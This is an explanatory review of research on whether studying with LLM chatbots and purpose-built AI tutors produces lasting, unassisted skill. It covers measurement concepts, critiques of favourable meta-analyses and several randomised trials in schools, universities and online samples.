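# Does Studying with a Chatbot Tutor Produce Lasting Skill or Only Confidence?

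## What would show that a student has learned from a chatbot?

Large language models (LLMs) are computer programs that learn statistical patterns from very large amounts of text and use them to write replies to requests. OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on an LLM, in November 2022. Students soon began using it and its rivals to explain lessons, check homework, draft essays and solve exercises. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) cites earlier work showing that people of college age send nearly half of all ChatGPT messages, and that more than a quarter of those messages concern learning.

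In this report, an LLM tutor is any LLM chatbot that a student uses to study, even if it wasn't designed for teaching. Many students feel they have learned a lot from one, but that doesn't mean they can show it on a test without the chatbot, whether that afternoon or a month later. Researchers disagree about whether they can, partly because they have measured quite different things and called all of them learning.

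### General-purpose chatbots and purpose-built tutors

A general-purpose chatbot, such as the standard version of ChatGPT, answers whatever a person types. It can give a student the complete solution to a maths problem or explain why one step works, depending on the request, so it can either support study or replace it. Replacing study in this way is called outsourcing, which means the student lets the chatbot do the work that was meant to produce the learning.

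A purpose-built tutor often runs on the same model as a general chatbot but is designed to teach. It may ask the student to try first, give a hint, or hold back the final answer. The difference can be small. In *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom*, Microsoft's Walker and Vorvoreanu (2025) observe that most such tools had until then been ChatGPT or something similar, with written instructions to act as an instructor or limit its answers.

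Holding back answers doesn't always help students. Khan Academy, an education nonprofit, first designed its tutor Khanmigo to reply with questions and never simply give the answer. Hardman's *From AI Tutors to AI Study Mates* recounts that the team then read the transcripts and saw students getting frustrated and dropping out. Khanmigo now encourages an attempt, gives a hint if the student is stuck, and walks through a worked example only after the student has really tried. Although both versions were purpose-built tutors, a test result for one would be little evidence about the other.

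### Four things a test can measure

Assisted performance is how well a student does while the chatbot is available, such as their marks on practice problems or the quality of an essay. Students take an immediate unassisted test right after studying, without AI. The test is also closed-book if they can't use notes or other resources. A retention test is an unassisted test taken days, weeks or months later. In a transfer test, students apply what they learned to problems that differ from the ones they practised.

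In this report, durable mastery requires success on the last two, so the skill has to survive a delay and carry over to new problems. This follows an older distinction that *The Wrong Test* (Cardoso-Silva, 2026) takes from the psychologists Nicholas Soderstrom and Robert Bjork. They reserved "learning" for relatively permanent changes that outlast practice and transfer to new contexts. They used "performance" for what can be observed during or just after practice, and found it an unreliable guide to learning. A student can do well today and fail the same task next month. Some educators, including Cardoso-Silva, object that a test taken without help doesn't measure how well someone can keep learning with help, but it does at least separate the student's ability from the chatbot's.

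Contractor and Reyes's own experiment includes most of these measurements. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic (blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing) and write an essay of about 500 words on it. Some students could use AI and others could not. The essay measured assisted performance for the AI group. Everyone then took a short multiple-choice test without any resources, which was the immediate unassisted test. About a week later, again without help, everyone took another test and wrote a second essay on the same topic in answer to a different prompt. The second essay was at most a weak transfer test, since only the question was new.

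The essay marks show why it matters which measurement a study reports. Graders rated the AI group's first essays 0.34 standard deviations higher than the other group's. Nobody could tell from the first essay alone how much of that advantage came from knowledge and how much from text ChatGPT had written. When the students wrote without AI a week later, the advantage was 0.24 standard deviations.

### How to read an effect

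Those last figures are standard deviation (SD) effects, the usual currency of this research. The standard deviation is a measure of spread: roughly, how far a typical student's score lies from the average. The formula is

SD effect = (average score of the chatbot group − average score of the comparison group) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

Dividing by the spread of scores lets a researcher compare results from a 20-question algebra test with results from a graded essay. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.2 would move a student from the middle of the comparison group to about its 58th percentile, and an effect of 0.7 to about its 76th. Meta-analyses, which average the results of many studies, usually report a version called Hedges' g, which uses the pooled spread of both groups. Because small samples slightly exaggerate the effect, Hedges' g also multiplies the result by about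 1 − 3 ÷ (4N − 9), where N is the number of students. With 40 students, this correction reduces the effect by 2 percent.

How much of a learning gain seems to last can depend on the unit used to measure it. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the immediate test, or 0.28 standard deviations (SD), and 3.9 points higher on the test a week later, or 0.21 SD. The advantage shrank by almost half in points but only a quarter in SDs, because scores were more spread out on the first test (an SD of about 26 points, calculated from the two figures) than on the second (about 19). The first test also had only five questions, so 7.2 points is about a third of a question per student.

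To measure a chatbot's effect on learning, a study needs to compare similar groups of students. Students who choose to study with a chatbot may be more motivated than their classmates, or further behind, and either difference could affect their scores. Random assignment addresses this by leaving the choice to chance. Contractor and Reyes ran pairs of computer labs at the same hour, randomly assigned each student to one lab or the other, and drew lots for which lab could use AI. With enough students, the groups should be similar in ability, motivation and everything else, so a later gap in scores is probably due to AI. Many studies instead give the chatbot to one existing class and compare it with another. In such a quasi-experiment, differences in the teacher, the timetable or the students may cause the gap.

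Random assignment determines who is offered a tool, but students still decide whether to use it. Only about 70 percent of the students whom Contractor and Reyes allowed to use AI did so. The gain of 7.2 points is an average over that whole group, including those who ignored the offer. If the offer did nothing for them, the average gain among users was about 7.2 ÷ 0.7, or 10 points. The effect of the offer is more useful to a school deciding whether to provide a chatbot, while the effect of use is more useful to a student deciding whether to open one. Researchers cannot safely compare users with non-users inside the AI group, because those students chose whether to use AI and the two groups may differ in other ways.

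What the comparison group did also matters. Contractor and Reyes point out that some experiments compare AI with a strong alternative, such as an active-learning class, and others with ordinary study, so a null result in one and a gain in the other need not conflict. And when students choose how long to work, a lower score may come from less study time rather than less effective study.

### What students think they learned

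Perceived learning is what students say they learned or expect to score. Researchers often measure it with a rating, for example from 0 to 10. A rating can show whether perceived learning rises or falls, but it can't be subtracted from a test score because the scales differ. To calculate the calibration gap, researchers need students to predict their score on the test's scale. The gap is the predicted score minus the actual unassisted score, so a positive gap means overconfidence and a negative one means underconfidence.

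Suppose two students, Mira and Tom, practise the same topic with a chatbot. Each then predicts their score out of 100 on a test they will take without help.

| | Mira | Tom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Practice score, with the chatbot | 92 | 70 |
| Forecast for the unassisted test | 80 | 62 |
| Unassisted test, same day | 55 | 66 |
| Unassisted test, one week later | 33 | 60 |
| Retention (later score ÷ same-day score) | 60% | 91% |
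| Calibration gap (forecast − same-day score) | +25 | −4 |

Mira is 22 points ahead in practice but 27 points behind on the test a week later, and she was the one who thought she had done well. Her forecast would be 47 points too high if it were compared with her score on the later test, so researchers studying overconfidence have to state which test the students were forecasting.

The retention figure can also mislead, because a student who scores 20 on both days has 100 percent retention but still knows very little. Tom's scores are good, but he has not yet been tested on new problems, so even he has not shown durable mastery. The table also doesn't show that the chatbot taught him anything, since he might have scored 60 before he began. To find that out, a researcher would need to test students before the session and compare them with a similar group who studied some other way.

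Perceived and actual learning can also differ in real data. *Training to Code with Generative AI* (2024) reports experiments in which using an LLM made students who were learning to program feel they had progressed more, even after the researchers controlled for their actual progress. Enjoyment is a poor substitute for a test for the same reason. Walker and Vorvoreanu note that many early studies of chatbots in education focused on motivation and engagement, which help people learn but do not measure skill.

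### Why the early positive findings do not settle it

By 2025 the published evidence looked strongly favourable. *Does ChatGPT enhance student learning?*, a meta-analysis by Deng and colleagues in Computers & Education, pooled experiments from December 2022 to August 2024 and found an average effect of 0.70 SD on academic performance. In May 2025 Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan of Hangzhou Normal University published a second meta-analysis, of 51 studies, which found an effect of 0.87 on learning performance. Taken at face value, these results would put ChatGPT ahead of intelligent tutoring systems, which are older programs built solely to help students learn. Lawson, Martella and colleagues (2026) make this comparison in *Color Me Confounded*, the most detailed critique of the two papers, as a reason to be suspicious of the results.

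The average may mix what students learned with what they could do with ChatGPT's help. Cardoso-Silva reports that Deng and colleagues flagged this problem in their own data. Of the 51 studies behind their performance estimate, nine let students use ChatGPT during the assessment and 33 did not report whether they allowed it. Only nine, fewer than one in five, clearly prohibited it.

Lawson and colleagues checked the individual studies and got a slightly different count. They found that students used ChatGPT during the final test in seven of the 63 comparisons they examined from Deng's meta-analysis, and in eight of 46 from Wang and Fan's. Their totals differ because they counted comparisons for all outcomes, including motivation, not just performance. In one of their examples, a translation experiment, one group translated the test passage with ChatGPT and the other did it by hand. That experiment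 tested ChatGPT's translations and provides very little evidence of what either group had learned.

Another 14 of the 63 comparisons did not measure learning directly at all, and relied on things like students' own ratings. With those gone, and one unclear case, 41 comparisons remained. In 27 of them the ChatGPT group did significantly better, in two it did worse, and in nine there was no significant difference; the other three were mixed or used unusable statistics. That still looks like a win for ChatGPT, so Lawson and colleagues asked whether the groups had differed in anything besides the chatbot. They checked three conditions:

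- both groups got the same general kind of instruction (if ChatGPT gave feedback, the other group also got feedback from somewhere)
- both had equal practice with the sort of task on the final test
- both spent the same time learning

Only one of the 27 favourable comparisons clearly met all three. Eleven clearly failed at least one, and the procedures for the other 15 were not described well enough to tell.

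This problem is serious, but it mostly reflects missing information. Six of Deng's 63 comparisons passed when Lawson and colleagues counted every unclear item as a failure, and 43 passed when they counted every unclear item as a pass. None of the nine comparisons with no significant difference clearly passed either, so poor reporting was not confined to studies with results favourable to ChatGPT. There is better evidence of bias in the instruction, which clearly differed between groups in 19 comparisons and favoured the ChatGPT group in 18 of them.

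Weidlich, Gašević, Drachsler and colleagues (2025) had already raised a similar objection to Deng's meta-analysis in *ChatGPT in education. An effect in search of a cause*. They argued that for an experiment to be interpretable, researchers must describe exactly what the chatbot group did, describe what the control group did, and use a valid measure of learning. Only a small minority of the studies they checked met all three requirements. They noted that the pooled figure might overstate or understate the benefit of ChatGPT.

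Wang and Fan's paper had worse problems. *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025)* reports many mistakes in the numbers Wang and Fan copied from the original studies. Lawson and colleagues found that one article on Wang and Fan's list duplicated another, one did not compare an experimental group with a control group, and one was itself a meta-analysis. Thirty-one of the 51 articles also appeared in Deng's review, so the two meta-analyses did not provide independent confirmation.

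The journal Humanities & Social Sciences Communications retracted Wang and Fan's paper on 22 April 2026, citing discrepancies that undermined the editor's confidence in the analysis and conclusions, as GovTech reported. By then other researchers had cited the paper over 500 times, according to Plagiarism Today's *Study Claiming AI Helps Students Learn Retracted* (2026). Deng's meta-analysis remains published, though its outcome measure has a known weakness. Lawson and colleagues, who revised their critique in June 2026 for the journal that published Deng's meta-analysis, note the retraction of Wang and Fan's paper but mention no retraction of Deng's.

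Barshay (2026), in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, reports that by October 2026 there were 39 meta-analyses of AI in education, all favourable. Doo and Park (2026), in *A Meta-Analysis of ChatGPT's Influence on Learning Achievement*, found an effect of 0.57 across 22 publications. For foreign languages, a meta-analysis of 48 controlled studies with 5,196 participants found an effect of 0.76, though Pedro (2026), in *Does generative AI help students learn a foreign language?*, warns against accepting this figure without checking the studies' quality.

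Such unanimity is a little suspicious. Barshay describes an audit of 14 of the 39 by Patrick O'Neill, who teaches at Ivy Tech community college in Indiana. One of the underlying studies compared nursing students who had three hours a week with an instructor using AI to students who had no study sessions. O'Neill also found that two-thirds of the calls for papers on AI in education had invited work on its benefits. That could lead to publication bias. If favourable results are published more easily than null ones, the average published result will be too high, however carefully someone computes it. O'Neill is pooling 44 better-designed experiments himself, and his results so far are much less favourable.

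Statisticians can estimate how much of an average effect might be due to selective publication. *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT* did this for Wang and Fan's data and found no evidence of an effect after the adjustment. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, by Bartoš and colleagues, reanalysed 1,840 effects from 67 meta-analyses and found severe publication bias and extreme differences between studies. Bartoš and colleagues call a positive effect plausible but the existing evidence too weak to base recommendations on, in a passage quoted in Code Acts in Education's *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education*.

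*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the rules of the final test matter. It pooled ten studies of students learning to program, with 1,069 participants. The average effect on exam performance was 0.14 SD, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.47, which is consistent with anything from modest harm to a fair-sized benefit. Seven of the studies barred AI from the exam and three allowed it, and this difference explained more of the variation in results than any other feature tested (p = 0.007). However, with only ten studies, six of them quasi-experiments, other differences between the courses could account for some of the apparent effect of the exam rule.

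## Does practice with a general-purpose chatbot lower scores once it is removed?

In three sets of randomised experiments, practising with a general-purpose chatbot lowered scores on a later unassisted test. The participants were Turkish high-school students revising maths, programmers learning an unfamiliar tool, and American adults working on fractions or reading questions. The average loss ranged from about 0.2 to 0.7 standard deviations. But the tests came within minutes of the practice, and the chatbot could give a complete answer to every practice problem, which limits how far the results apply to other kinds of study.

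### Nearly 1,000 students in Turkey

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2025) reports an experiment at a large Turkish high school. In the autumn of 2023, about fifty classes in grades 9 to 11 each had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15 percent of the semester's maths. In each session, the teacher reviewed a topic and solved examples on the board. Students then worked on practice problems and took a closed-book exam without a laptop.

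The first version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, includes all the practice and exam problems. Teachers wrote them so that each exam problem resembled a practice problem. In one session, for example, 11th-graders practised finding the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. The exam then asked for the line through (1, −2) perpendicular to −x + 2y = 4. A student who had understood the first problem would have a good chance of solving the second, unlike one who had copied the answer.

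The groups differed only in what they could use during practice:

- The control group had textbooks and course notes.
- The GPT Base group also had laptops with a chat window much like ChatGPT's, running OpenAI's GPT-4 model. Its hidden instructions told GPT-4 to tutor the student, but also to follow the student's instructions, so it usually gave a full solution to anyone who asked.
- The GPT Tutor group had the same window and model, with much longer instructions. These contained the correct solution and teachers' notes on common mistakes, and told GPT-4 to give hints and never the whole solution.

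GPT Base behaved like a general-purpose chatbot, and GPT Tutor was a purpose-built tutor. The school had placed students in ordinary classes at random, and the researchers randomly assigned whole classes to the three groups, as far as the timetable allowed. Their main analysis covers 839 students and excludes honours classes, which the school did not fill at random, and students who skipped a background survey.

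Control students averaged 28 out of 100 on the practice problems and 32 on the exam. On the practice problems, GPT Base students scored 13.7 points (48 percent) higher than the control group, and GPT Tutor students scored 36.1 points (127 percent) higher. On the exam, GPT Base students scored 5.4 points lower than the control group. This 17 percent loss, which the experiment is known for, can sound bigger than it is because the control average was so low. The difference is about 0.19 SD, enough to move a student from the middle of the control group to roughly its 42nd percentile.

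The size of the loss depends on the analysis. The 5.4-point figure comes from a regression that adjusts for earlier grades, teachers and other differences. A simpler comparison, which Bastani and colleagues had registered in advance, gave a loss of 3.5 points, or 11 percent of the control average. Their other variations gave losses of between 4.1 and 6.9 points. All the losses were statistically significant, so the conclusion that practice with the chatbot lowered scores seems fairly secure.

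GPT Tutor students scored 0.4 points below the control group on the exam. The margin of error runs from about 3 points worse to 2 points better, so any real effect was probably small. This is a better result than GPT Base's, but it is poor for a tutor whose students scored more than twice as high as the control group in practice. Both tools narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker students during practice, but the gap returned on the exam.

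"Harm" here means a lower score than the control group, which worked with a book. The lower score doesn't show that students knew less than before the session, because they took no test just before practising. The GPT Base group may have learned something from the teacher's examples and then gained less from practice than their classmates did.

### Was the chatbot a crutch?

Bastani and colleagues considered two explanations for the lower exam scores. GPT-4 might have taught students wrong methods, or students might have used it as a "crutch" and skipped the thinking that would have prepared them for the exam.

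GPT-4 made enough mistakes for the first explanation to be plausible. The researchers sent GPT Base the students' most common message, "What is the answer?", ten times for each of the 57 practice problems. It answered correctly 51 percent of the time, used a wrong method 42 percent of the time, and made an arithmetic error 8 percent of the time.

These mistakes let the researchers detect copying. They estimated that GPT Base students would score about 36 points above the control group on a practice problem that GPT-4 always got right, and about 9 points below it on one where GPT-4 always used a wrong method. Arithmetic slips lowered scores about as much as wrong methods did, although high-school students should find slips easier to catch. Many students seem to have copied whatever the chatbot gave them.

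If GPT-4's wrong methods had also misled students, the exam loss should have been larger on problems whose practice version it tended to get wrong. The researchers found no clear sign of this and concluded that using GPT-4 as a crutch was the main cause. But the exam evidence is weaker than the practice evidence, and some of the harm may have come from bad answers. The estimated extra loss from wrong methods was 2.9 points, with a standard error of 4.0, which does not rule out a sizeable effect. The estimated extra loss from arithmetic slips was 9.9 points, on the edge of statistical significance. On problems that GPT-4 always got right, the exam loss was 3.5 points, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

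The message logs give more direct support for the crutch account. In the first session, 38 percent of GPT Base students' opening messages repeated the question, which the chatbot already had, and 29 percent asked for the answer. By the fourth session, 26 percent repeated the question and 36 percent asked for the answer, so experience had not made students more inclined to work problems out themselves. These figures may understate the copying, because the researchers counted messages like "can u solve this question" as requests for help.

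Students behaved differently with GPT Tutor. By the fourth session, their most common opening message was an attempted answer (24 percent), followed by a request for help working out the problem (22 percent). They sent more messages per problem than GPT Base students and spent about two minutes (13 percent) longer with the tool.

Unlike GPT Base, GPT Tutor was given the correct solution and instructed to withhold it. The experiment can't separate the effects of these two differences, so it doesn't prove that withholding answers prevents harm. A version that gave correct solutions freely would have helped separate them, and one of the later experiments used something close to it.

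### What the Turkish students believed

After each exam, students rated how much they had learned in the session, from "nothing at all" to "a great deal", and how well they had done on the exam. GPT Base students scored lower than control students but did not rate their learning or their exam performance significantly lower. GPT Tutor students rated their exam performance significantly higher than control students did, although their scores were no better. They also found the practice session more useful, but did not report learning significantly more overall.

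These verbal ratings can't be used to calculate a calibration gap, but the errors are still interesting because students made them just after the exam, when they had fresh evidence of what they could do. Students also said how many minutes of the exam they would give up to have the chatbot's help. GPT Base students offered about 2.2 minutes more than the control group, and GPT Tutor students about 3.7 minutes more. That may be sensible, since a chatbot would have raised their marks whether or not it had taught them anything.

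Students with high marks were over-optimistic too, according to Knowledge at Wharton, which is published by the business school where several of the researchers work. It also reports that teachers tended to make the opposite mistake and dismiss AI's advantages.

### Programmers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) found a larger loss among adults who already had considerable related skill. Working with the AI company Anthropic, they recruited 52 programmers who used the language Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for writing programs that handle several jobs at overlapping times. Of these programmers, 29 had been coding for at least seven years, although press accounts describe the participants as mostly junior.

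After a warm-up, everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks in Trio. One was to write a timer that printed each passing second while other parts of the program ran. Everyone could read the instructions and search the web. Half could also use a chat assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could see their code and write complete solutions to both tasks. Then everyone took a 14-question quiz, without AI, that covered the ideas behind Trio, reading code and finding bugs.

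The AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the other group 67 percent (InfoQ, 2026). Shen and Tamkin put the difference at 0.74 standard deviations (p = 0.010). Each group had only 26 people, and a standard approximation gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations, so the true loss may be much smaller or larger.

The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner on average, which was not a significant difference. The time saved was small partly because some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing messages to the assistant. Everyone with AI completed the second task, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time. The group without AI still did better on the quiz, despite completing slightly less of the work.

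Shen and Tamkin think that running into errors explains much of the gap. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical AI user. Some of these errors came from misunderstanding Trio, and people had to learn how it worked before they could fix them. The groups differed most on the debugging questions, as this explanation would predict. However, the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance, so it supports the explanation only tentatively and would need a follow-up test.

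They also watched recordings of people in the AI group and sorted 24 of them by how they had used the assistant.

| Pattern of use | People | Quiz score | Minutes on tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% | 22 |
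| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with a few questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Repeatedly had AI check or fix the code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

Averages calculated from the table are about 69 percent for the twelve people in the top three rows and about 33 percent for the twelve in the bottom three. People without AI averaged 67 percent, so the better patterns preserved learning but did not clearly improve it. People who typed out the AI's code by hand did no better than those who pasted it.

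The table suggests, but can't establish, that asking for explanations caused the higher scores, because people chose how to use the assistant. A confident programmer may be more likely to ask about concepts and fix their own errors, while someone who repeatedly asks for a fix may already be struggling. The 86 percent average also comes from only two people.

Unlike the Turkish students, the programmers seem to have noticed the difference. Those with AI rated their learning lower, and some wrote that they had been "lazy" or still had gaps in their understanding. Both groups answered soon after a test, so having just been tested doesn't by itself explain why only the programmers noticed.

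### Giving up sooner

A lower score can mean that someone doesn't know how to solve a problem, or that they stopped trying. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tried to measure both. They recruited 1,222 American adults online for three experiments of about 15 minutes each. About half the participants in each experiment practised with GPT-5 in a sidebar, then lost it for the last three problems. Control participants did all the problems without AI. Anyone could skip a problem, and pay did not depend on the answers.

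| Experiment | People analysed | Solved on the test (AI group / control) | Effect | Skipped on the test (AI group / control) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fractions, first version | 305 | 57% / 74% | −0.45 SD | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, second version | 585 | 71% / 77% | −0.20 SD | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | −0.42 SD | 8% / 1% |

The first version had a serious flaw, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people who were bad at fractions could reach three by asking GPT-5. Together with an attention check, this rule removed 43 of 163 control participants but only six of 191 in the AI group. The remaining control participants were therefore better at math, and some of the 17-point gap probably existed from the start.

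The second version fixed this by excluding people based on a short pretest taken before anyone had AI. It also gave control participants a sidebar of worked examples that disappeared before the test, so both groups lost a form of help. The gap in accuracy shrank to 6 points but remained significant (p = 0.019). Among people who had answered every pretest question correctly, it was 7 points. The difference in skipping was no longer significant (p = 0.24). This is the most trustworthy experiment on fractions, and the effect it found is small. On a three-problem test, 6 points is less than a fifth of a problem per person.

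The reading experiment, based on practice questions for the SAT college-entrance exam, provided stronger evidence that people gave up, but it was the smallest of the three experiments. AI users skipped 8 percent of the test questions, while control participants skipped 1 percent (p = 0.008). Any answer given in under five seconds counted as a skip.

Skipped problems counted as wrong, so giving up could account for part of the lower scores. In each experiment, the extra skipping was about half as large as the loss in accuracy, so roughly half of the loss would remain even if people would have solved every extra problem they skipped. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers make unaided work feel slow, and that people who haven't worked alone don't find out what they can do. Both ideas are plausible, but skipping in a short online job with fixed pay may be weak evidence of whether a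 student would give up on an exam that mattered.

These experiments help answer the question the Turkish one left open. GPT-5 had the correct solution to each fraction problem in its instructions, so bad answers can't explain the loss. In the second version, 61 percent of the AI group said they had mainly used it to get answers, and they solved 65 percent of the test problems. The 27 percent who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 percent, close to the control group's 77 percent. The remaining 12 percent, who said they had not used the AI, solved 89 percent. The three subgroups' pretest scores did not differ significantly, but people had again chosen how to use the tool, so the subgroups may have differed in skill or motivation in ways that a pretest of three easy problems would miss.

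Cheating is another concern in online experiments. Shen and Tamkin found in their first pilot study that 35 percent of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and a stricter warning only reduced this to about 25 percent. They moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. Liu and colleagues asked participants not to use AI and required answers as fractions to discourage calculator use. The measured loss would be too large if control participants cheated more than the AI group on the final problems, and too small if the AI group cheated more by opening another chatbot.

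### How far the results reach

The experiments are better evidence about the minutes after practice than about lasting skill. None included a retention test, so the gap might have grown or vanished by the following week. They weren't demanding tests of transfer either. One of the three final fraction problems had already appeared during practice with the same numbers. The Turkish exam was slightly more demanding because its problems were new, though they used the same ideas.

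The exposure was also short. Most participants used the chatbot for well under an hour, and even the Turkish students had only four sessions. Over a longer period, people might learn to use chatbots better, although there is no sign of this in the GPT Base logs, or the effects of missed practice might accumulate. Testing these possibilities requires studies of longer use, such as one on homework in China.

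GPT-4's accuracy in 2023 is a poor guide to that of current models, and chatbots were new to many students then. Dolan (2026), in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, lists this novelty and the use of a single school and subject as limits on the Turkish results. A more accurate chatbot would remove the danger of learning a wrong method but make copying more rewarding, and the losses with GPT-5 suggest that better answers alone don't solve the problem. The GPT Tutor result may be more out of date. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, told Dolan that they had tested one tool with "fairly simple prompt engineering".

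All three studies also gave people reasons to let the chatbot do the work. Practice marks counted towards the Turkish students' grades. Shen and Tamkin told the programmers to finish as fast as they could. In their second and third experiments, Liu and colleagues told the AI group to feel free to ask for answers, and paid everyone the same regardless of effort. People who use a chatbot because they want to understand a topic might do better. But plenty of homework has a deadline and a mark, so these conditions are fairly realistic.

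The kind of task probably matters too. People learn to solve equations, write code and answer comprehension questions by practising, and in these experiments the chatbot could do the tasks for them. Contractor and Reyes's undergraduates also had an unrestricted chatbot but scored higher on tests taken without it, perhaps partly because they needed a new topic explained rather than practice at a task.

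## Can a chatbot built to teach raise scores on tests taken without it?

In several randomised trials, chatbots built to teach raised scores on tests taken without them, although other trials found no effect. GPT Tutor, the hint-giving tool in the Turkish experiment, had little effect on exam scores. Some later tutors did better, and the gains in the larger trials that found one were mostly between 0.15 and 0.35 SD. But the comparison groups varied widely: some students attended a class, some chatted with a human tutor, and some used the same chatbot but got their practice problems in a different order. A bigger gain in one trial than in another therefore doesn't necessarily mean a better tutor.

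### A physics tutor at Harvard

The best-known success comes from Physical Sciences 2, a Harvard physics course for life-science students. In autumn 2023, Gregory Kestin and Kelly Miller, who teach physics there, tested a custom tutor on 194 students. They and three colleagues published the results in Scientific Reports in 2025, after the Harvard Gazette described the main findings in *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024).

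The study used a crossover design. In the first week, one group learned a topic in class while the other learned it at home with the tutor. The next week, the groups swapped methods for a second topic. Every student therefore learned one topic each way, so a difference in ability between the groups could not favour either method overall. Each topic was also taught both ways, so an easy topic could not give the tutor an advantage. The topics were surface tension and fluid flow, and the group using the tutor did better on both.

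The class set a high standard for comparison. Kestin's students work on problems with their classmates instead of listening to traditional lectures. He gives them feedback, and they get short explanations after they have struggled a little. Miller said the course was already "very, very well taught."

Kestin tried to build the same style of teaching into the tutor, PS2 Pal, which ran on one of OpenAI's GPT models. KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time* lists some of his instructions. PS2 Pal had to keep its replies to a few sentences, reveal only one step at a time, and encourage students to try a problem before it gave the answer. Kestin also supplied the correct solutions and the feedback notes he planned to use in class. Both groups worked on the same activities.

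Students took a brief test before and after each lesson. From the same starting level, they averaged 4.4 after working with the tutor and 3.6 after the class. The researchers described the gain with the tutor as about double, which implies a starting score of about 2.8 and gains of roughly 1.6 points with the tutor and 0.8 in class. The tutor's advantage was less than one point on a short test, but students spent less time with the tutor and reported feeling more engaged and motivated.

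The trial shows that students did better with this tutored lesson than in this class, but it does not show which part of the arrangement produced the gain. Students at home could set their own pace, get individual feedback, and ask questions without classmates listening. The trial had no third group working at home with the same activities and a written answer key, which would have shown how much the chatbot itself added. It also had no group using ordinary ChatGPT, which would have tested Kestin's view that his instructions made the difference.

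The researchers also scheduled the home sessions and supervised them over Zoom to make sure students used the tutor. KQED questioned whether even motivated Harvard students would use it regularly on their own. Kestin sees it mainly as a way to introduce a topic before class. When he tried it as a homework assistant, early signs suggested that it helped with basic problems but not with advanced ones.

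### Human tutors and AI in British schools

A trial in five UK secondary schools came closer to isolating what AI adds to tutoring, because its comparison groups included pupils with human tutors. The LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi (2025), in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, tested LearnLM, a Google model trained further for teaching. The 165 pupils, aged 13 to 15, used Eedi, an online maths platform, in May and June 2025.

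Eedi divides maths into short units of multiple-choice questions. Pupils who got the first question in a unit wrong received help, and the researchers randomly assigned each pupil to one of two kinds. Some got a written hint prepared for that mistake. The rest entered a live chat, and for each chat the platform randomly chose either a human tutor or LearnLM with a human supervisor. LearnLM had the question, the pupil's wrong answer, and an explanation of the misconception behind it. It was instructed to ask questions that would lead pupils to find their own mistakes.

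| Result after help | Written hint | Human tutor | Supervised LearnLM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same question right on the second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| At least one later answer right on the same topic | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question of the next unit right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The last row is the most useful because pupils had to answer a question on a new topic before getting any help. LearnLM's advantage over written hints was 10 percentage points, and the researchers were almost certain it was real. Its advantage over human tutors was 5.5 points, with a 95 percent credible interval from −1.4 to 12.4. They put the probability that LearnLM was truly better at 93.6 percent, which is encouraging but leaves a fair chance that it had no advantage. The test of transfer was also modest, because each unit builds on the one before and pupils could get a quarter of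 the questions right by guessing.

In this trial, seventeen experienced tutors checked every message LearnLM drafted and could edit or replace it before the pupil saw it. They sent 74.4 percent of its 3,617 messages unchanged. In a later review, they found only five factual errors and nothing harmful. The most common reason for an edit, in 44 percent of cases, was pacing, because LearnLM often kept asking questions after the pupil had understood or lost patience. Early users of Khan Academy's Khanmigo had become frustrated with a similar style. An unsupervised LearnLM might have put off some pupils in the same way, so the trial is evidence of how a human tutor with AI drafts compares with one without them.

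The measured difference between the two kinds of chat may also be too small. The platform randomly assigned the tutor for each chat, so the same pupil could get LearnLM in one unit and a human tutor in the next. Anything useful the pupil kept from the first session would then raise the score credited to the second. On the other hand, Google and Eedi were testing their own products, and they called the trial exploratory.

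### Chatbots in lessons led by teachers

Two larger trials used a chatbot as part of a lesson with a teacher. De Simone and colleagues (2025) studied 759 secondary-school students in Nigeria, some of whom practised English with Microsoft Copilot in after-school classes. Copilot is a general-purpose chatbot, so the teaching design came mostly from the teachers who guided its use. According to Contractor and Reyes's summary of the trial, students who used Copilot gained 0.24 SD in English over students without AI.

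The students also scored 0.21 SD higher on their school's regular third-term exam. This result is more impressive because the school set the exam for its own curriculum, and the researchers could not fit it to what the chatbot had covered. De Simone and colleagues also reported a combined score that included knowledge of AI and digital skills. Contractor and Reyes leave that score out of their comparison because the programme taught those skills directly to only one group.

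The Nigerian study compared a whole programme with no AI. The programme included a chatbot, a teacher's guidance and an after-school class for practice, any of which could have raised scores. A school that gave students only Copilot accounts would have little reason to expect the same gain.

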